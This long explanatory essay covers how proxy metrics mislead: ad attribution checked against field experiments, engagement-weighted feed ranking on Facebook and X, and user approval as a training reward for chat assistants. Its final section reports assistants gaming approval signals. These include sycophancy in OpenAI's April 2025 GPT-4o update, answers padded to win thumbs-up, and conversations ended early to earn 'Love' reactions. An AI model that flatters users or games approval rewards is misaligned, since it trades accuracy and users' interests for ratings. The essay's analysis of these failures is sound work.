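*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments on eBay's search ads. Part of the work used random assignment across 210 American media markets to compare how sales changed in places with and without the ads. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. Ads on searches that included eBay's name had no measurable short-term benefit.

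Ads on other searches influenced new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went toward frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change, and the average return was negative. A real company's budget thus showed the same pattern as the newcomers and returners above. Lewis and Wong describe it as a massive misallocation caused by relying on credited clicks.

eBay was unusually famous, which limits how far the result on brand searches carries. A small shop that stopped buying ads on its own name might find a competitor's ad above its link. The experiment also measured short-term sales, so it could have missed an effect that takes longer to show.

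### Whether better data can replace the experiment

Most advertisers measure an ad's effect without experiments, by comparing people who saw it with people who did not and trying to correct for differences between the two groups. Gordon and colleagues tested this method on 15 American Facebook campaigns from 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users.

Facebook had randomly assigned users to a test group or a control group. When the advertiser's ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. Because the swap came after the auction, the software's targeting of likely buyers affected both groups equally and did not distort the comparison. The researchers then estimated the ad's effect from the test group alone, as an ordinary advertiser would have to, and compared that estimate with the experiment's result.

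One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. The paper disguises the purchase rates by multiplying them all by the same number, which leaves the comparisons intact. The scaled rates were 0.079% for people who saw the ads and 0.025% for people in the test group who did not. An advertiser who compared the two would conclude that the ads had increased purchases by 216%. (The paper gives 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) The increase measured in the experiment was 73%. Adjusting for age and gender alone gave 222%, while the methods with the most data gave between 74% and 100%, except for one that gave 37%.

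The estimates for other campaigns were much less accurate. In one where only 6.6% of the test group saw the ads, the experiment found a 2.4% increase in purchases, too small to distinguish confidently from zero, while the lowest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. In another, the experiment also found a 2.4% increase, but every method that adjusted for more than age and gender produced an estimate that the ads had reduced purchases by 6% to 14%. An advertiser therefore can't correct such an estimate by dividing it by a standard factor. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three or more whichever method the researchers used.

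The researchers may have needed better data and more modern methods. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tried both on 663 Facebook experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond to the ad. One method, matching, compared people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicted both each person's chance of seeing the ad and their purchases, then used these predictions to correct the estimate of the ad's effect.

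| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Median estimate by matching | Median estimate by machine learning | Median error of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and other early steps | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Filling a basket and other middle steps | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Purchases and other final steps | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

The last column is calculated from the error in each experiment, in percentage points, so it does not equal the difference between the medians. The published article, *Close Enough?* (2023), revises the figures slightly, to a median increase of 6% for final steps and a median error of 62 points.

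Both methods were usually more accurate than a plain comparison, but neither was reliable. They did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser than on campaigns that sought new customers. The researchers blame the data more than the methods. To correct for the selection, an advertiser would need the details of each auction, which platforms typically do not keep.

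Advertising can still work, and 1,160 of the 1,673 results in the larger study showed a statistically significant positive effect. The figures don't directly measure the error in last-click attribution, which counts only people who clicked and doesn't estimate what they would have done without the ad. But far more elaborate methods failed with some of the best data available, so a simple rule for sharing credit seems unlikely to succeed by adding more customer data.

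### Real effects that attribution misses

So far attribution has mostly given ads too much credit, but it can also give them too little. A person may see an ad on her phone and buy in a shop, or buy after the attribution window has closed. Google also cannot report view-through conversions from browsers that block cross-site tracking.

*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) analyses sales that one platform creates and another records. A viewer discovers a product through an ad on a video app but doesn't trust the app's checkout, so they buy the product from a large online marketplace. The marketplace records the sale but doesn't share that record with the app, so the ad looks ineffective and the brand cuts the ad's budget.

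In Konitzer's model, τ is the share of persuaded buyers who buy elsewhere and φ is the share of those purchases that tracking still connects to the ad. The ad then gets credit for a fraction

κ = 1 − τ(1 − φ)

of the sales it caused. If it persuades 1,000 people, 30% of them go to the marketplace and tracking recovers none of those sales, the ad gets credit for 700. The effect on the budget can be larger than the effect on the count. Suppose sales grow with the square root of spending, and the brand spends until the measured return on the last dollar falls to a fixed minimum. It will then spend κ², or 49%, of what it would spend if it could see every sale.

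The "own goal" of the title is a more surprising result: a better ad can earn less credit. Suppose an improved ad persuades 1,200 people instead of 1,000, but the additional buyers are warier of the app's checkout, and the share of all buyers who buy elsewhere rises from 30% to 45%. Credited sales fall from 700 to 660. This requires distrust to rise quickly as the ad improves, which the model assumes. Konitzer offers no field data on how often this happens, and works for GrowthLoop, which runs the kind of experiment the paper recommends. The TikTok results can't show how often it happens either, because a person can become a TikTok user only on TikTok.

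The cannibalization rate can reflect both kinds of error, but the errors can cancel out. With 700 credited sales and 1,000 caused sales, the rate is −43%. Li and colleagues treat a negative rate as a sign that attribution missed some contacts or that the ads led people to arrive through other channels. But suppose a channel is credited with 300 sales but caused only 100 of them, and that it caused another 200 uncredited sales. Its rate is zero, although two-thirds of its credited sales would have happened anyway.

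Changing the attribution rule tends to reduce one error and increase the other. A longer view-through window credits the ad with more purchases by people who took three weeks to decide, but also with more by people who never noticed it. Konitzer explains that multi-touch attribution can't help with the marketplace sales because it only redistributes credit for sales the advertiser can see. An experiment avoids both errors if it counts purchases wherever they occur. That is hard when the marketplace won't disclose who bought what, so a brand may have to compare total sales between regions instead.

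### Automated ad buying and AI sales agents

Google's automated ad bidding can take view-through conversions into account in campaigns for Android apps and, as an option that is off by default, in some YouTube campaigns. In the app campaigns, having half of the ad on the screen for one second can count as a view, and an installation within the next 24 hours counts by default. The ad can therefore get credit for an installation by someone who had already decided to install the app and only scrolled past the ad that day. The rule doesn't show how many installations Google's ads cause, but it rewards the software for showing ads to such people.

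The TikTok study adds recent field evidence that attribution in a large advertising operation can credit ads with several times what they caused. After TikTok's teams began to shift spending using a correction based on experiments, the measured cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points. Other things may have changed in the same period, but the fall is what one would expect if attribution had been misdirecting spending.

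We can fairly safely infer that fuller automation makes this worse when the target is credited sales. A system that chooses the audience, channel and budget has more ways to reach people who are already about to buy than one that only sets bids. If its target were the sales it caused, it could use the same freedom to find persuadable people.

The case of AI sales agents rests more on inference, because none of these experiments involved one. The mechanism requires a rule that credits the agent with any revenue that follows a contact, an agent that can influence whom it contacts or when, and a vendor that trains or selects the agent by its credited total. The shop's chat agent meets all three conditions. An agent that had to greet every visitor on arrival could still get too much credit, but training could not raise its total by steering it toward visitors with full baskets.

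Everyone who encounters a website's chat agent has already come to the shop, so the agent resembles the campaigns aimed at past customers, where the Facebook estimates were least reliable. The size of the error may differ, though. An agent can tell a customer whether a shoe runs small, which a banner ad can't, so it may cause a much larger share of the sales that follow it. It may also lose credit for customers who chat on the website and then buy from a marketplace. It would therefore be an overreach to apply TikTok's 64% to 77% to a chat agent's bill.

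Unlike a bidding formula, an agent built on a language model can reason about incrementality, which is useful. If the shop showed such an agent the credited sales and costs of its two channels, the agent might well suspect that the retargeting ads were getting credit for sales they didn't cause. But it couldn't work out from those figures that retargeting caused 100 sales and video 250, even if the owner clearly asked it to count only caused sales. To estimate how many sales the retargeting ads caused, it could propose turning them off in half of the country for a month. A vendor paid a commission on credited sales has little reason to build an agent that proposes such tests.

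## Engagement as a measure of what users want

An advertiser knows that it wants extra sales, and it can estimate them with an experiment. A company that runs a social media feed has a less definite aim, such as showing people posts they will be glad to have seen. It can withhold the feed from a random group to learn how much the feed changes what people do, but this won't show whether people were glad to have seen the posts.

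Most companies measure what users want by engagement, meaning recorded use of a service, such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. These records cost almost nothing, are available immediately and cover every user. Using them this way assumes that people engage with what they want. In a feed, what economists call revealed preferences (wants inferred from behaviour) can differ from stated preferences (wants people report when asked).

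### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender is a program that chooses which items to show each person and in what order. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), so the program has to leave out nearly everything. It gathers some candidate posts and predicts, for each one, how likely this particular viewer is to like it, click on it or reply to it, and how long she will look at it. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

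score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is a prediction and each w is its weight. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

Suppose an app has three posts to show a user. It gives a like a weight of 1, each second of viewing a weight of 0.01, and a reply a weight of 2. The company is considering raising the weight on replies to 10 because it wants more conversation.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected viewing | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
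|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair video | 8% | 1% | 30 seconds | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 10 seconds | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| "Ban bicycles from main roads" | 4% | 6% | 10 seconds | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The change moves the provocative post from last place to first. Her tastes have not changed, and all nine predictions may be correct. She probably would reply to the third post, to say that it is nonsense, but the prediction does not distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. With these figures, the provocative post comes first whenever a reply is given more than 4.8 times the weight of a like.

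In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement weights, as Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company adjusts the weights often and stores them separately from the program's code. On August 13, 2026, X released the working weights again, with much more of the surrounding system, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that release, counts about sixty predictions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20, and reporting the post −234.

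People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score much. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the reply adds only 0.025, even though replies have ten times the weight. A high weight on replies therefore doesn't prove that a company wants quarrels.

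### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service.

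Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that the ranking had already valued emoji reactions at five times as much as likes since 2017. According to an internal note reported by CNN, Facebook built the first version of MSI in just over a month. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", that significant research lay behind it, and that the company had tested several versions.

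By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests from August 2018. The effect on users is less clear. In a survey by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) cites a 2018 Facebook experiment in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another comparison, which surveyed 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a holdout group that had kept the old one for six months. The experiments are better evidence of the ranking's direct effect, because complaints in a survey could have many causes.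 They suggest that the effect on users was small, although the announced purpose was to improve their well-being.

Publishers noticed a larger change. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had caused it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried to avoid harsh attacks but used what worked.

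These statements come from sources with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party might prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tone. Nieman Lab, describing data from the tracking company NewsWhip about 14 months after the change, reports that divisive topics and "angry" reactions were prominent on Facebook, but adds that this might have happened without the change. Still, several political parties and a publisher independently described the same incentive, which is the one the points would create.

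Facebook later removed parts of the system:

- In spring 2020 it reduced "downstream MSI" for posts on civic and health topics. This was a bonus for posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests had shown that reducing it limited the spread of false content.
- By September 2020 emoji reactions earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.
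- In August 2021 it announced wider tests of giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

The company was slower to make repairs that might reduce engagement. An employee who briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version of the first change but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

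### Gaming by publishers and selection by the ranker

BuzzFeed and the Polish party gamed the metric by changing what they published to earn more points. But the ranking can favour provocative posts even when nobody games it. Someone who posts "Ban bicycles from main roads" may sincerely want that and never have thought about algorithms. The recommender still puts the post first because people reply to it.

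Page operators can also game engagement metrics without provoking anger. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted high engagement.

Platforms can act against gaming without changing the goal of their ranking. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X uses its AI system, Grok, to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its creator revenue-sharing programme. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that, in a later release of X's code, posts that Grok labels as fishing for replies get no ranking credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule was already active because one switch was missing from the public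 code. If the rule works, it will stop people from ending every post with a question they don't care about, but it won't affect sincere posts that make readers furious.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

To measure the ranker's own contribution, researchers have to compare different selections from posts that people had already written. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, conducted in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each participant the roughly twenty tweets in random order and asked, for each one, what emotions its author expressed, how it made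 the participant feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's timeline and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
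| Hostility toward the opposing political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

If the answers followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would express more anger than 68% of chronological tweets, but users would prefer it to only 52% of them. Overall, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. This was a small improvement for a system built to find what each person likes, especially since Twitter's own experiments had shown that it made people spend more time on the service.

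Milli and colleagues set out their hypotheses in advance, and GPT-4's ratings of the tweets broadly agreed with the readers'. But the participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats, and rating twenty tweets in a row differs from scrolling past them. The comparison also covers only one point in time. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm favoured them, those tweets would appear in both timelines, and the audit would understate the algorithm's total effect.

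Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer an explanation of why what users engage with differs from what they say they want. In September and October 2024, they compared how much 715 American users valued things such as caring, tradition and achievement with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between users' values and those expressed by accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation with the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.15, so on average it promoted posts that fit users' values less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

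People's likes and reposts correlated fairly well with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In the 2026 weights, the ratio is 10, or 40 for original posts when the viewer and the poster follow each other. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users reply to posts they object to and the algorithm, trained on those replies, shows them more such posts. Their data fit this account but do not test it, and the evidence on individual behaviour comes from only 961 actions by 149 people.

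### When longer sessions are worth less

The problems described so far come from particular weights, and a company might fix them by choosing better ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a more basic problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest, who had been hoping someone would take the bowl away, eats the new chips too.

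Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one, system 1, reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to continue. After each post, system 2 still has a use for more with probability q. Once it has no more use for them, further posts are worth nothing to it. Each useful post is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's judgement as what the user really wants.

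A session's average length follows from these assumptions. The user gets 1/(1 − q) useful posts on average. After that, she sees one more post with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). So

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

Let v be 1.5 and W be 1. The platform now tries three changes to its content.

| | p | q | Useful posts | Further posts | Session length | Net value |
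|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Richer content | 0.50 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive content | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more compulsive content | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so an experiment that measured only length would rate them equally. In one, the user is better off, while in the other she loses three quarters of what she gained from a visit. In the last row, her sessions would be the longest, but she foresees this and never opens the app. The model can thus produce a familiar pattern in which engagement climbs steadily until a heavy user suddenly quits.

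Appealing to impulse is not necessarily bad. A post can appeal to both systems, and whether more engagement makes people happier depends on what kinds of content the platform can choose from. The model assumes that the user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, although many people open one out of habit, and it offers no field estimate of p or q. Its main contribution is to show that a well-meaning company can have perfect records of session length and still be unable to tell which row it is in.

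### Whether feeds change what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user's tastes as fixed. A more worrying claim is that a recommender might raise its metric by making people's tastes easier to satisfy. Suppose a man reads about cooking and cycling and clicks on 10% of the posts in his feed. If the feed switched to political outrage, he might click on only 8% in the first month, but then get drawn in and click on 20% after that. A ranker that chooses each post for its immediate score would not make the switch, because outrage does worse at first. A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over a whole year might, because his average for the year would be 19% instead of 10%. As with the shop's sales agent, this could happen without anyone intending it.

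The nearest field evidence supports only the first part of this claim, that feeds can change people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For instance, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%).

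Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts the algorithm had led people to follow, which stayed in their feeds afterwards. The algorithm thus had a lasting effect on what people saw, and perhaps on what they wanted. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so one may also have been more open to persuasion than the other.

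X's algorithm promoted conservative content, and some people who saw more of it changed their views, which could happen with any feed or newspaper. This does not show that users became easier to please, or that X's training favoured the posts because of their effect on users. The stronger claim is still a plausible inference from how reinforcement learning works, and it is most relevant to systems that developers train on weeks or months of behaviour.

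### What engagement gets right

People mostly engage with things they like. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts matched users' values, and in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets. Ranked feeds also keep people coming back. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram tested nearly chronological feeds, which cut time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users on chronological feeds spent less time and returned less often, a difference that lasted for months or years.

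Time spent is weak evidence of what users want, because people may keep scrolling when they would rather stop. Return visits are better evidence, since people have more opportunity to think before opening an app than while scrolling. Chronological feeds also have problems. In the 2020 experiments, they raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds did better on this measure at least partly because they used quality scores as well as engagement.

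Experiments have found limited support for the fear that ranking by engagement makes people more hostile or extreme. Academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 election found that replacing the ranked feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes in ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or dislike of the other party in either direction.

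But an experiment of this kind changes the feed for only some users, while publishers go on writing for everyone. If publishers have become angrier to suit the algorithm, people with chronological feeds read the angrier posts too, so the comparison misses that change. Peretti complained of this kind of effect. The X experiment also showed that turning an algorithm on can have an effect even when turning it off has no measurable effect. More targeted changes can matter too. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed changed how people felt about the other party.

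### Retention, controls and surveys

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their review after a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and a research institute. They found that many platforms already supplement engagement with other signals. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents or from what participants reported about their own companies, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

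One option is to judge changes by whether people keep using the service over months or years. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks, which can give the wrong answer. Facebook once removed some of its quality scores, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, so the removal would have looked beneficial in a short test. After two years, the group was less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

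A company cannot wait two years to choose among hundreds of weights. Even large platforms can run long tests on only a few combinations, so they look for early measures that predict retention. More active behaviour, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, tends to predict it better. Retention also doesn't capture harm that doesn't drive people away. In the example above, compulsive content cut the net value of a visit from 4 to 1, but the woman still had a reason to come back.

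Controls such as "show less" let people object directly, but on most platforms only a few percent of users adjust the ranking in any way other than choosing whom to follow. In its 2023 lawsuit against Meta, Massachusetts quoted an internal company document about an option to hide the number of likes. When users had to turn the option on, 0.72% did so. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. We can't tell from either figure how many people wanted the option, and an estimate based on usage would differ by a factor of almost fifty depending on the default.

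Even a small number of objections can improve a feed if a model learns to predict them. In a 2022 Facebook test, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. X has been raising its penalty for posts that a viewer is likely to mark "not interested", from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in the release that Mick describes. Organised groups can use such buttons to bury posts they oppose, so some platforms limit how much any one user's objections count.

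A platform can use surveys to ask users more directly about the true outcome, and sending them to a random sample makes them harder to game. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. Almost all posts go unrated, so a model has to predict the answers, much as developers of chat assistants train models to predict users' ratings. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. A signal that weak can still help if its errors are unrelated to what users value. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" cut views of misinformation by 12%.

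Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Most ratings on a five-point scale are also fours and fives. A company can choose the question that gets the answer it needs. Former employees have claimed that Facebook adopted "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question for that reason weakens the survey as independent evidence of what users want, though it might be a sensible way to select posts.

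To see what a feed based on stated preferences would look like, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers ranked hostile tweets lower in cases where stated preferences were tied, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The researchers chose this tie-break because of their own view of what is good for public debate, not because users had asked for it.

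## User approval as a reward for AI assistants

A chat assistant writes its own answers, whereas a feed only selects posts people have already written, so optimizing an assistant can change what it tells people. Developers can also ask users to rate answers, as ChatGPT does with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings seem closer to what users want than clicks do, because they express a judgement. But a rating only records whether someone liked the answer when she read it, and she may have asked because she couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

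### How ratings reach the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI trains a model to imitate good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each reward shapes how the final model behaves.

Approval can enter this process in three ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model. This gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

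P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, so an error that the raters consistently miss does not lower an answer's score. Developers can also train a model to predict whether users will give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. They can also run an A/B test, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare their ratings and usage. A company that never trained on thumbs ratings could still end up with a flattering assistant if it released whichever version won such tests.

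Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an unrepresentative sample of users' opinions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chat model in commercial use, reports that users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the concrete answer that follows. As a result, the paper found, a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when exchanging thanks and good wishes, which rewarded flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted thumbs as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

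*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar problem in an A/B test of three versions of an assistant, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The reward was the predicted chance that a user would add a "Love" reaction. Versions that gave this prediction more weight received more Love reactions, but the version that gave it the most weight began ending conversations unnecessarily, as one would expect if people react most warmly to goodbyes.

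### Why people approve bad answers

Users face the same obstacles to checking outcomes as other buyers, such as delay and lack of expertise. They may also enjoy hearing that they are right.

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to seek approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes its usual form as "overly flattering or agreeable" answers. A kind tone alone isn't sycophantic. A clearer sign would be an assistant that calls the same essay strong when the user says she wrote it and weak when she says a rival did.

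Some field evidence suggests that users reward answers that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users favourably rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that could disempower them, for instance by distorting their view of reality. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

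On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. For example, suppose a user shows the assistant a poor business plan. The main signal scores honest criticism at 0.8 and flattery at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs have 20% of the weight, criticism scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.58. If their weight rises to 50% and both signals' scores stay the same, flattery scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60.

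The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidates for an update to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

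OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

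Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The public reaction differed greatly from the A/B test, perhaps because praise is easier to believe in private than when thousands of people are posting theirs online. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

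The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which validated users less, replaced it as the default in August.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. This last change matters most because the April tests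 had correctly shown that users liked the model.

The harm is harder to establish. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits alleging wrongful death. These cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many involved the April update, which lasted only days.

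### What remains disputed about engagement

OpenAI has acknowledged training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it lists "usage patterns" among the results it examines in A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Neither they nor OpenAI, in its two accounts, said that the model was trained on return visits.

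It is also unclear whether return visits affected the decision to release HH, because users preferred its answers too. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its accounts don't describe retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have been the cleanest way to isolate the data's effect. But the Times reports that teams inside the company also concluded that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

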